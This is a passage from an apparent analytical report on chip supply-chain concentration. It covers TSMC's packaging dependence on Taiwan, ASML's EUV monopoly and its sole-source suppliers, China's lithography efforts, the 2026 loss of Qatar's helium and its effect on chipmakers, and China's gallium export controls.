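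Packaging is the greater weakness. In July 2026 TSMC produced some of the first Arizona-made processors for Nvidia's GB300, the system built around the B300. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that the processors still had to be flown to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging before they could go into servers, some of which Foxconn and Wistron can assemble in Texas. If Taiwan were blockaded, the Arizona factory could keep making processors but have nowhere to package them. Intel packages chips in New Mexico, but a processor designed for CoWoS would need changes to work with Intel's method.

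Amkor, an American packaging company, may be the first to fill the gap. In June it signed a 10-year agreement with TSMC (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026) that allows TSMC to buy packaging and testing from Amkor (Evertiq, *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US*, 2026). In September Amkor nearly tripled the planned cleanroom space at its Arizona campus, from 33,000 to about 93,000 square metres, and raised the investment to $12 billion. It said that customers' commitments already exceeded the space in the first phase, which suggests that demand is strong and that the plant will have little spare capacity in an emergency.

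Time and the need for a second group of equally experienced engineers seem to be bigger obstacles to TSMC's expansion abroad than money. TSMC estimated in October that the higher costs of its factories abroad would take nearly 2 percentage points off its gross margin in 2026, and 3 to 4 points in later years. On this year's revenue, 2 points are about $3.5 billion, which a company with a margin of 66 percent can afford.

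Most of the new capacity will also be in Taiwan. TSMC plans 13 leading-edge and packaging factories there over the next several years and five or six elsewhere, so about 70 percent will be on the island. This fits its 2025 statement that Arizona would eventually have about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips. The company is also considering sites in Texas and is in talks about using Terafab, Elon Musk's factory project, though Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared plant.

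TSMC's production in Arizona already gives some protection against an earthquake in Tainan, as long as the packaging lines elsewhere in Taiwan survive. Until packaging opens in Arizona, it gives almost none against a blockade. It also cannot protect customers from a fault in TSMC's processes or software, which all its sites share. Samsung's factory in Texas and Intel's in Arizona are more independent of TSMC, but customers would have to redesign their chips to use them. Even an accelerator that TSMC made and Amkor packaged entirely in Arizona would need memory, most of which comes from South Korea, and a substrate containing Japanese film and glass.

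## ASML's lithography machines

ASML is the only maker of the machines that TSMC uses to print the finest layers of its chips, in both Taiwan and Arizona. It assembles them in Veldhoven, in the south of the Netherlands. Samsung and Intel use the same machines, and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory use them for their newest memory chips. Building chip factories in more countries therefore does not reduce dependence on ASML.

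### How the machine works

A lithography machine shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and projects a smaller image of that pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The Rayleigh criterion gives the size of the smallest feature it can print, or critical dimension (CD):

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ covers the rest of the process. The feature sizes below assume a k₁ of 0.3. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, use a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an NA of 1.35, so they print features of about 43 nanometers. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, so ASML's standard EUV machine, with an NA of 0.33, prints features of about 12 nanometers, and its newer High-NA machine, with an NA of 0.55,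 prints features of about 7 nanometers.

Light this short is hard to produce and handle. No ordinary lamp or laser emits enough of it, and both air and glass absorb it. The machine therefore works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses:

1. A generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second into a chamber. Each droplet is roughly a third as wide as a human hair.
2. A powerful carbon-dioxide laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it. The second turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons, and the plasma emits EUV light.
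3. A curved mirror collects the light, while a flow of hydrogen keeps most of the tin off its surface.
4. More mirrors shape the beam and direct it at the mask, which is itself a mirror with the chip's pattern on it.
5. A last set of mirrors shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and projects it onto the wafer.
6. The wafer moves along and the machine prints the next area. ASML's newest standard model, the NXE:3800E, gets through 220 wafers an hour.

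Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of EUV light. After eleven reflections, about 2 percent (0.7¹¹) of the light is left. The power of the light source therefore limits how fast the machine can print. Sources in current machines produce about 600 watts, and ASML demonstrated one of 1,000 watts in 2025.

### Parts with a single maker

ASML designs and assembles the machine, but most of the parts come from its suppliers. ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to its *Strategic report*. Zeiss, a German optics company, is the only maker of the mirrors. It polishes them so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its largest bump would be less than a millimetre high. Trumpf, a German machine-tool maker, is the only supplier of the laser. The droplet generator and plasma chamber come from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013.

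Akimitsu's index of 10,000 for lithography counts only the final seller, so it would still be 10,000 if ASML had three mirror suppliers instead of relying on Zeiss. A fire at Zeiss could stop deliveries as completely as one at ASML's own plant in Veldhoven, possibly for longer, because Zeiss had to build its own equipment just to measure the mirrors. ASML bought 24.9 percent of Zeiss's chip-optics business for €1 billion. It also funds some suppliers' research when they cannot or will not. This funding keeps the suppliers going but gives them little reason to work for a competitor.

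### How the monopoly formed

Researchers in Japan and the United States showed in the 1980s that mirrors could print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The American work moved to three national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley. When government money ran short, Intel and other chipmakers formed a company in 1997 to fund the research, which cost about $250 million. The chipmakers needed a manufacturer to turn the results into a product. Nikon and Canon were the strongest lithography companies at the time, but American officials did not want to hand the technology to Japanese competitors. They let ASML join the research program in 1999. Two years later ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last large American lithography company, which also had rights to the research.

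ASML delivered its first two EUV test machines in 2006. The mirrors worked, but the light source was far too weak. In about 2011 the source produced around 10 watts, while volume production needed 250. ASML reached that level in 2017 and shipped its first machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. Customers began using EUV commercially in 2019. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* puts the development time at nearly two decades.

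In 2012 three of ASML's customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, helped fund its technology by buying 23 percent of the company for about €3.9 billion and promising another €1.4 billion for research over five years. The research money mattered more for the technology because ASML passed the proceeds from the share sale on to its other shareholders. Some of the research money was for larger wafers, a project the industry later dropped.

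Nikon and Canon had built EUV test machines too, but both gave up around 2010. Each would have had to spend billions developing a machine that perhaps five companies would buy, and the largest of those were about to fund ASML. Both still compete with ASML in DUV machines.

This monopoly was less accidental than most of the concentration in the chain, because a government chose who could use the early research and three customers chose which company to finance. The cost of development has since made it harder for competitors to challenge ASML. The company spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, up from €2.0 billion in 2019, and could spread that cost over €32.7 billion of sales.

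### Output, price and installed base

ASML is increasing production quickly. The table covers its standard, or low-NA, machines. The sales figures come from ASML's *Financial performance*, and the capacity figures come from its July results (ASML, 2026).

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | Sold |
| 2025 | 44 | Sold |
| 2026 | about 65 | Capacity |
| 2027 | about 85 | Planned capacity |
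| 2028 | about 110 | Under study in July |

ASML also sold two High-NA machines in 2024 and four in 2025, and expects customers to start using them for high-volume production in 2027. Sales of EUV machines came to €11.6 billion in 2025, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, or an average of €242 million for each of the 48 machines. The standard model costs somewhat less than this average and the High-NA model much more.

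ASML's annual figures from 2018 to 2025 add up to about 300 EUV machines. Nearly all of them are probably still in use, since customers still use about 95 percent of the lithography systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years.

Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* reports that by July customers had booked virtually all of the extra capacity for 2027, and many had made down payments. ASML told analysts then that it could carry out the expansion in its existing clean rooms (StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026), which makes its suppliers the more likely bottleneck. By October the plan already looked too small, and Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML was looking for ways to exceed it.

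### What would happen if production stopped

If ASML stopped supplying lithography machines, chip factories could keep printing with the ones they own, so the halt would first hurt companies with new factory buildings that have no machines yet. TSMC's third Arizona factory would be in that position if the halt came before September 2027.

If ASML delivers 65 standard machines in 2026, the world will have about 365 EUV machines at the end of the year. If deliveries then stopped throughout 2027, it would still have 365 at the end of that year instead of 450, or 19 percent fewer. A chipmaker needs months to install a machine and approve it for production, and a wafer can take up to six months to become finished chips. Data centres would therefore start to receive fewer accelerators than they otherwise would about a year after deliveries stopped.

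Chipmakers could partly offset the loss in two ways. They could buy ASML's upgrades for their installed EUV machines. The NXE:3800E prints 37 percent more wafers an hour than the previous model, so upgrading older machines could raise output. But upgrades need parts, and whatever stopped new machines might stop those too. Chipmakers could also print some layers with DUV machines, splitting one fine pattern into two or more coarser ones and printing them in turn. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes advanced chips this way because it cannot buy EUV machines. This method takes more masks and steps and usually yields fewer working chips. A factory with an EUV process would also have to redevelop much of that process.

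A loss of spare parts and servicing would be worse than a halt in new deliveries alone, because it would also reduce the number of working machines. Tin slowly dirties the collector mirror, droplet generators wear out, and the laser needs regular maintenance. ASML therefore keeps engineers and spare parts close to its customers' factories. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's sales.

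It is hard to say how fast output would fall without this support, because no large chipmaker has had to run EUV machines without it. If a factory lost 2 percent of its EUV capacity each month, it would have 78 percent (0.98¹²) left after a year. It could slow the decline by taking parts from one machine to repair the others. ASML's machines can last for decades if someone keeps making parts for them. Nearly all of the PAS 5500 models, which date from the early 1990s, are still in use, but ASML has had to redesign some of their electronics because the original components are no longer available.

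Which of these losses came first would depend on the cause of the halt. If a fire destroyed the assembly halls in Veldhoven, ASML's service engineers elsewhere could keep working, at least until parts ran low. The loss of Zeiss's mirror plant would stop production of new machines and, some time later, the supply of replacement mirrors.

### The Berlin fire

A fire at ASML's Berlin plant in January 2022 was a small test of concentration risk. ASML acquired the plant in 2020 when it bought Berliner Glas, a German maker of optical and ceramic parts. The plant makes wafer clamps, which hold a wafer flat while the machine prints on it, and parts that hold the mask. The fire broke out in a production building during the night before January 3 and burned about 200 of the site's 32,000 square metres. Smoke spread to a neighbouring building, but nobody was hurt.

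Four days later ASML said it could deal with the damage to DUV parts. The fire had also hit part of the area that made wafer clamps for EUV machines, and the company was still working on a recovery plan for that area. It was worried about new machines and spare clamps for customers. On January 19 it said it did not expect a significant effect on its output for the year.

The deliveries support this. ASML shipped 54 EUV machines in 2022, against a plan of about 55. It counted only 40 in that year's sales, mostly because of a practice it calls fast shipment. To save time, it ships machines before the final tests and books the sale only after the customer accepts them. Fast shipment may have hidden a delay of a few weeks, but it is unlikely to have hidden one of several months.

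The fire shows that ASML can recover from damage to part of one workshop, even one that makes something no one else does. It is weak evidence that ASML could recover as well from a larger loss. Most of the Berlin site survived, as did the people who knew how to make the clamps, and a clamp is easier to make than a Zeiss mirror. With somewhat worse luck, the fire at this plant, which few chip buyers had heard of, could have delayed the world's supply of EUV machines.

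### China's EUV programme

A second supplier would need much more than a prototype. Its machine would have to produce EUV light, print accurate patterns with it, and turn those patterns into working chips. The machine would then have to run day and night in a factory at a competitive cost, and the supplier would have to build dozens a year. ASML needed about 12 years to get from its first test machines to a model for volume production.

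China has come closest to building its own EUV machine from scratch. A team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation in Daily Sabah (2025). The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor. Reuters' sources said that it produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic (Asia Times). Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* describes the lack of mirrors as good as Zeiss's as one of the main obstacles. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior executive at Huawei, which coordinates much of this work, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*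 (2026)).

The same month, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company with roots in a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed an EUV light source of its own. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that its power is just over 15 watts and that 90 percent of its components come from China. That is about a fortieth of the power in ASML's current machines. If printing speed fell in proportion, a machine with this source would print five or six wafers an hour instead of 220. The company hopes to sell the source, which is only one part of a lithography machine, in three to five years. It still has to raise the power and, as Li (2026) points out in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, show that the source is stable over long periods.

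Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can build a commercially viable machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its export restrictions are pointless. These doubts are compatible with the 2030 target, since a laboratory can make a few working chips long before a factory can make them profitably. At ASML's pace, a prototype from 2025 would lead to volume production in about 2037. China could be faster, because it knows which design works and has hired people who helped to build it, but it would have to be much faster to affect the supply of AI chips before the early 2030s.

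China's progress with the older DUV machines gives some idea of how far it is behind ASML. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type of DUV machine, in the summer of 2026. ASML has sold such machines for about two decades. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the best-known machine from the suppliers Huawei finances contains Zeiss lenses of a kind that Zeiss sells only to ASML. If that is right, China could not build many more of these machines without finding another lens maker.

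A Chinese EUV machine would mainly protect Chinese chipmakers. TSMC, Samsung and Intel probably could not count on buying it, for political reasons on both sides.

### Canon and the new light sources

Canon's alternative is nanoimprint lithography, in which a machine presses a mask with a raised pattern into liquid resin on the wafer and then hardens the resin. Canon put its machine on sale in October 2023 and says that it can print features of 14 nanometers, fine enough for a 5-nanometer process. The machine doesn't project light onto the wafer, so it needs no EUV source or Zeiss mirrors, and it costs far less than an EUV machine. But because the mask touches the resin, a speck of dust can damage the mask, which then prints the same fault on every chip. Contact also makes it difficult to align one layer with the next. Canon delivered a machine to a Texas research institute in 2024. Memory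 chips are the more likely first use, because they contain spare cells that can replace faulty ones. Nanoimprint remains a research tool for AI processors, which have many more layers to align.

Substrate, a San Francisco company, wants to replace the whole EUV machine with one that uses X-rays from a particle accelerator. In 2025 it published images of very fine test patterns and said it aimed to produce chips in its own factories from 2028. Making a complete processor is much harder than printing sharp test patterns, and Substrate would have to learn to run a chip factory while perfecting the machine.

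xLight, another American start-up, has a more modest plan. It is developing a free-electron laser, a large accelerator that produces EUV light and could feed several lithography machines at once. The U.S. government agreed in late 2025 to invest up to $150 million in it. If the laser works, chipmakers will have a second source of EUV light that needs neither tin droplets nor Trumpf's lasers. They would still have to shine that light through an ASML machine with Zeiss mirrors, and a fault in the shared accelerator would stop every machine connected to it.

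## The loss of Qatar's helium in 2026

A chip factory can keep printing with the lithography machines it already owns, but it needs regular deliveries of gases. Helium is one of the hardest of these gases to replace. In March 2026, Iranian attacks stopped production in Qatar, which had supplied about a third of the world's helium, and the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out, almost completely closed. A long stoppage at the chip factories would have reduced the supply of new accelerators. The factories avoided a broad stoppage, although most of the lost helium was still missing in the autumn.

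### What helium does in a chip factory

Chipmakers use helium mainly to cool wafers, above all during etching, when a machine cuts away material to shape transistors and wiring:

1. The wafer lies in a chamber at very low pressure, on a chilled plate that grips it with static electricity.
2. The machine turns a gas into plasma, which eats away the exposed parts of the surface and heats the wafer.
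3. The wafer and plate touch at only some points because neither is perfectly flat. The near-vacuum in the gaps between them carries away hardly any heat.
4. The machine feeds helium into the gaps through small holes in the plate. The helium takes heat from the wafer to the plate, and a coolant inside the plate removes it.

Temperature affects how fast the plasma cuts, so a wafer with a hot spot ends up with features of different sizes. Factories also use helium to carry other chemicals into the machines and to find leaks, since its small atoms escape through gaps that block other gases. 张 cites an estimate by Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, that 40 to 50 percent of the machines in a chip factory use helium.

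The possible substitutes for helium all have serious drawbacks. Nitrogen conducts heat only about a sixth as well. Hydrogen conducts heat slightly better than helium, but it burns and can react with the materials on the wafer. Neon is as unreactive as helium but conducts heat only about a third as well, and Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that it would cost far more. A factory could run some steps at lower power to produce less heat, but it would make fewer chips and would have to retest each changed step.

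### A by-product that boils away

Helium forms underground as uranium and thorium decay, and some of it collects with natural gas beneath impermeable rock. It makes up only a few hundredths of a percent of the gas in Qatar's North Field, too little to be worth extracting alone. But a liquefied natural gas (LNG) plant has to cool the gas to about −162°C anyway, and helium does not liquefy at that temperature. The plant collects the helium, which is still a gas, purifies it and cools it to −269°C, where it becomes liquid.

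Helium production rises and falls with LNG production, whatever the price of helium. A closed LNG plant will not reopen even if the helium price rises tenfold.

Liquid helium is also hard to store. Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, reports that insulated shipping containers hold it for 35 to 48 days. After that it warms, turns back into gas and escapes through the safety valves. The voyage from Qatar to East Asia takes several weeks, which leaves little time to spare. Longer storage requires bulky high-pressure tanks or suitable caverns, which are rare. The U.S. government once kept a large underground reserve in Texas, but it completed the sale of that system to the gas company Messer in 2024, according to St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*.

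By the index from the first section, the world helium market is less concentrated than the markets for most of the physical inputs to AI. *Helium under pressure* (Kgasago, 2026) puts 2025 output at about 81 million cubic metres in the United States and 64 million in Qatar. If Qatar's output was a third of the total, the world produced about 190 million cubic metres and the American share was about 42 percent. The squares of those two shares add up to roughly 2,900.

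The largest Asian buyers' imports were much more concentrated than the world market. South Korea got about 65 percent of its helium imports from Qatar, according to a Fitch Ratings report that Chan cites. Hsiao (2026) found in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier. Rare gases include neon and other gases, so the share for helium alone may differ somewhat. Taiwan's rare gas imports would score at least 7,700 on the index (88²), well over twice the world market's score.

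Buyers had some reason for confidence in Qatar, because the plant at Ras Laffan had run for three decades without an interruption to supply, as Bloomberg's *Strikes on Qatar’s LNG Crown Jewel Reshape the Future of Gas* (2026) points out. Buyers could tell from this record that the plant was well run, but they could learn little from it about the risk of war.

### The attacks and the closure of the strait

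Iran attacked Ras Laffan at the beginning of March and again in the middle of the month. News reports sometimes conflate the attacks, but statements by the state company QatarEnergy clarify the sequence. On March 2, after a drone attack, the company stopped producing LNG and "associated products", which include helium (S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026)). On March 4 it declared force majeure, meaning that events beyond its control prevented it from fulfilling its contracts. There is no agreed date for the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, but Reuters' *Gas giant QatarEnergy throttles LNG supply by declaring force majeure* (2026) described shipping there as almost at a standstill by March 4.

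The lasting damage came later, when missiles hit Ras Laffan on March 18 and in the early hours of March 19. They damaged two of the site's 14 LNG production lines, known as trains, and Pearl, a plant that turns natural gas into liquid fuels. QatarEnergy estimated that the two trains accounted for 17 percent of its LNG exports and would take three to five years to repair. It also estimated that Qatar would lose about 310 million cubic feet of helium a year, or 14 percent of its helium exports.

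The 14 percent covers only the helium lost to physical damage, which would still be missing after the strait reopened. Qatar's customers lost nearly all of its helium at first because the whole site had already stopped. The Daily Tribune's *17% of export capacity knocked offline* reports that QatarEnergy's chief executive, Saad al-Kaabi, said production could not resume until the fighting ended.

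Even that part may return sooner than the LNG. S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes* (2026) attributes the lost helium to the damage at Pearl. The statement reproduced in KeyFacts Energy's *QatarEnergy Update Following the Missile Attacks on Ras Laffan Industrial City* (2026) is ambiguous, because it gives the helium figure after describing both the trains and Pearl. In December al-Kaabi expected Pearl to restart within weeks but the two trains only in 2029, so the helium could return almost three years later if it depends on the trains rather than Pearl.

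Helium was a minor concern for QatarEnergy. The company estimated its lost revenue from the damage at about $20 billion a year. At the October spot prices 张 gives, $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, the missing helium would be worth $190 million to $370 million a year, less than 2 percent of that. QatarEnergy would decide when to restart based on LNG prices and the safety of ships, and chipmakers' need for helium would hardly affect the decision.

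Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, told Chan that the closure had also trapped about 200 of the special containers in the Middle East. Each costs about $1 million, and the industry has few spares, so producers elsewhere could have helium to sell but no containers to ship it in.

### Two forecasts from March

In the third week of March, Kornbluth warned that the real shortage was still a few weeks away, because containers that had left Qatar just before the war were still arriving in Asia. He expected the shortage would probably be worst at the start, while suppliers found other sources and moved containers into position. He had thought that Qatar might at best resume some helium production after about six weeks, but after the missile strikes he considered that highly unlikely.

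In *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, a March 31 analysis for the research firm TechInsights, Hutcheson (2026) predicted that the loss of Qatar's helium would most likely be a "nothing burger" for chip sales. He had compared sales after nine earlier disasters in the industry with their five-year moving average. One of them had destroyed half the world's capacity to make a packaging material. In the twelve months after the nine disasters, sales averaged less than 1 percent above trend. Hutcheson credits the industry's purchasing managers, who he says find new supplies faster than their counterparts at car companies.

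Hutcheson has only nine cases and concedes that the monthly differences could be noise. His average is centred on each month, so it includes sales from after the disaster, and a long slump would pull it down and look smaller than it was. Total sales can also hold up while one kind of chip runs short, especially if prices rise. Still, his figures would have shown a collapse in production, and he found none.

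The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Kornbluth was describing the helium market and Hutcheson was describing the chip market. Kornbluth also told Chan that suppliers put chipmakers and hospitals first in a shortage, so he too thought that other buyers would bear most of it. Kgasago, an economist at the Qatar Financial Centre, was more worried about chips. He wrote in April that chip production could face "meaningful constraints" if the disruption lasted through the end of the summer.

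### Prices and production up to December

The disruption lasted through the summer. In June, QatarEnergy was ready to restart the undamaged trains and could have reached full output from them within a month, according to Reuters' *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). But ships still needed a safe route, and the Strait of Hormuz was still closed in mid-September (Gnana, *Qatar LNG won’t return to normal when Hormuz reopens, executives say*, 2026). By October, 张 reports, Qatar had resumed some helium production and a few more ships were risking the passage, though traffic was far below its prewar level.

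Spot prices for helium, which buyers pay for single shipments, had doubled by March 21 and tripled by October. But Kornbluth says spot sales normally account for only about 2 percent of the market, because producers sell most helium under long contracts. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announced an average increase of more than 30 percent across its helium products for July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). That increase is a better guide than spot prices to what ordinary customers paid.

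Chipmakers could easily afford either increase. *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, values all the special gases and chemicals used in chipmaking at roughly $5 billion a year, about half a percent of the $1 trillion in chip sales. If the whole $5 billion went on helium and its price tripled, the extra cost would equal 1 percent of chip sales. The true figure is much smaller, because helium is one of many materials in that total.

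Production also held up. In *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, a July 31 article for the Taiwanese technology news service DIGITIMES, Wang (2026) reported that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had so far avoided broad helium-related disruptions to production. That wording does not rule out smaller disruptions. In November, a chemist who follows the helium market told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company closing a plant.

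On the evidence so far, Hutcheson's forecast for chips and Kornbluth's for helium were both right. The conditions under which Kgasago warned of widespread production cuts came about, but the cuts did not. Other helium users had a harder time. CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* (2026) described American industry in October as desperate for answers.

### How long a stock of helium lasts

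A factory that loses only some of its deliveries can stretch its stock for longer than the size of the stock suggests. Let S be the stock, measured in days of normal use. Let u be the factory's current use and d its remaining deliveries, both as fractions of normal use. The stock shrinks by u − d each day, so the time to survive is

T = S / (u − d)

If a factory with 60 days of stock loses 65 percent of its helium deliveries, the share that South Korea gets from Qatar, the other 35 percent still arrives. The stock then lasts 60 / (1 − 0.35) = 60 / 0.65, or about 92 days. If recycling also cuts the factory's purchases by 20 percent, the stock lasts 60 / (0.80 − 0.35) = 60 / 0.45, or about 133 days, which is about 44 percent longer.

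New suppliers can make the stock last even longer. If the same factory buys 30 percent of its normal use from another seller, its stock shrinks by 15 percent of a day's use each day and lasts 400 days. If it buys 45 percent, the stock stops shrinking. If a factory had bought 88 percent of its helium from Qatar, as Taiwan may have done, its 60-day stock would last 68 days, or 88 with recycling.

The formula assumes that the factory can use its whole stock and that none of it boils away. A factory that keeps liquid helium in shipping containers would lose some of a 60-day supply before it could use it all.

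### Which buffers explain the outcome

The calculation helps test whether stocks alone kept the factories going. Helium that left Qatar before March 2 would have continued to arrive for about four weeks, until about March 30. A factory that could last 92 days from then would have run out on June 30, and one that could last 133 days would have run out on August 10. A factory with 60 days of stock and no new suppliers would therefore have run out by the summer.

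Larger stocks could have lasted much longer. Jong-hwan Lee, a professor of semiconductor devices at Sangmyung University in South Korea, told Chan that Samsung and SK hynix probably had several months of inventory. The period from March 30 to early December is about 250 days. A South Korean company that lost 65 percent of its deliveries would need about 160 days of stock to last that long, or about 110 days with recycling, and either amount fits Lee's estimate.

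SK hynix said in March that its inventory was sufficient, but both companies declined to tell Chan how much helium they held. Karen Hui, a critical-minerals specialist at the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, takes the opposite view from Lee. She says in *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026) that big chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea tend to keep little in reserve. If she is right, new suppliers must have mattered more and arrived sooner.

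By mid-July the United States had become the largest source of helium and other rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). 张 reports that US helium exports had grown by 70 percent since the war began. But Qatar's lost output equaled almost four-fifths of US production in 2025, and a large helium plant can't be built in a few months. Some of the extra exports came from helium stored in underground caverns. Most of the rest was probably helium that other customers went without.

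Those customers could free up a lot of helium, because chipmaking accounts for only an estimated 10 to 15 percent of world demand. If the world lost a third of its supply and chipmakers kept their full share, everyone else would have to cut their use by a little under 40 percent. If suppliers also protected medical users, whom Kgasago puts at 23 percent of demand, the remaining customers would have to cut theirs by about half. These customers include welders, laboratories, rocket companies and sellers of party balloons. The cut would be severe, but some of them could switch to argon, postpone work or do without.

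Most likely, stocks and cargoes already at sea kept the factories supplied in the spring, and American helium gradually took over. The American helium went to chipmakers because they were willing to pay and suppliers gave them priority. The evidence does not show how much each of these factors contributed. Customs figures record where imports came from, but not how much helium a factory used, recycled or took from its tanks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company stayed supplied because it had paid for a large reserve or because its supplier served it first.

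There could also have been a small loss of production that the published figures don't show. Chipmakers were selling everything they could make in 2026, so revenue rose even where output hardly did. The switch to high-bandwidth memory probably explains most of the slow growth in memory shipments, but a loss of 1 or 2 percent from helium rationing would not stand out in those figures.

### The neon shortage of 2022

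Chipmakers had faced a similar loss of neon supply four years earlier. The lasers in DUV lithography machines use a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, partly from raw gas that Russian steelworks collected. Both stopped production when Russia invaded in February 2022. Prices rose many times over, but no large chipmaker had to stop its factories.

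Stocks helped then too. Neon prices had already jumped once, after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and some chipmakers had responded by finding other suppliers and adjusting their lasers to use less gas. Neon production is also easier to expand than helium production, because neon comes from ordinary air and any steelworks with a large enough air-separation plant can add equipment to collect it. Chinese producers expanded, the South Korean steelmaker POSCO had just begun production, and by October 2022 SK hynix was getting about 40 percent of its neon from within South Korea.

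New neon producers could replace most of the lost supply within about a year. Helium producers need the right gas field as well as the equipment, so the industry got through 2026 mostly by moving existing helium from some users to others. The neon shortage is encouraging evidence of chipmakers' ability to obtain scarce materials, but not of how fast the world can replace Qatar's helium.

### The new dependence on American helium

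Asian chipmakers have replaced Qatar with another dominant supplier, the United States. American helium does not pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States is not a likely target for missiles. But Wyoming's energy authority, cited by 张, says that a single plant in the state produces most American helium. Marketplace puts Wyoming's share of world supply at 20 percent, which would be closer to half of American output. In either case, a fire or a long breakdown at that plant would remove a large part of the supply that replaced Qatar's.

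A government could also restrict helium exports. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April to protect its own users, and China temporarily banned exports. American customers are already competing with Asian ones. Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, buys from three helium suppliers, one of which has restricted its deliveries. On October 23 the U.S. Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials. The listing makes more federal finance available to producers and commits the government to closer monitoring, which should help supply in the long run. It also shows that the government now considers helium a matter of national security, though it does not restrict exports.

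*First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27* (Varghese, 2026) reports a new timetable for Qatar that al-Kaabi gave on December 5. He expects the two damaged LNG trains to return in the second half of 2029. QatarEnergy will keep extending its other declarations of force majeure as long as conditions in the strait require it. The first train of North Field East, a large expansion whose design includes helium production, should start in the first half of 2027. Its helium would add to world supply but would come from Ras Laffan and leave through the same strait.

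## China's controls on gallium

Gallium became scarce outside China because the Chinese government restricted its sale, whereas Qatar's helium was cut off by war. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in December 2024. A government can change such rules suddenly, so buyers had to guess what it would do next as well as find the metal.

### A by-product of aluminium

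Gallium is common. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), an annual summary by the US Geological Survey (USGS), puts the average gallium content of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, at 50 grams per tonne. At that concentration, the roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite mined each year would contain about 22,500 tonnes of gallium, but the world produced only about 900 tonnes of new gallium in 2025.

No ore is rich enough to mine for gallium alone. Most producers recover it while turning bauxite into alumina, the white powder from which smelters make aluminium:

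1. An alumina refinery dissolves crushed bauxite in hot caustic soda. The aluminium and some of the gallium go into solution, and the refinery filters out the rest as red mud.
2. As the liquid cools, aluminium hydroxide crystallises. The refinery heats the crystals to make alumina and reuses the liquid, so gallium builds up in it with each cycle.
3. A gallium plant passes some of this liquid through columns of resin beads, which hold on to the gallium.
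4. The plant washes the gallium off the beads and uses an electric current to turn it into metal that is about 99.99 percent pure.
5. Specialised refiners purify the metal to 99.9999 percent or better for chipmakers.

Many alumina refineries could add the last three steps, but gallium would earn them little. A refinery that sells a million tonnes of alumina at $350 a tonne takes in $350 million. Selling 50 tonnes of gallium at $300 a kilogram would add $15 million.

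China's share of world output rises at each stage of production. It mines about a fifth of the world's bauxite, refines nearly 60 percent of the alumina, and produces 99 percent of the primary gallium, which comes from ore rather than scrap. Akimitsu points out that nobody reports gallium reserves because gallium has no deposits of its own, but the bauxite figures fit the pattern of graphite and cobalt.

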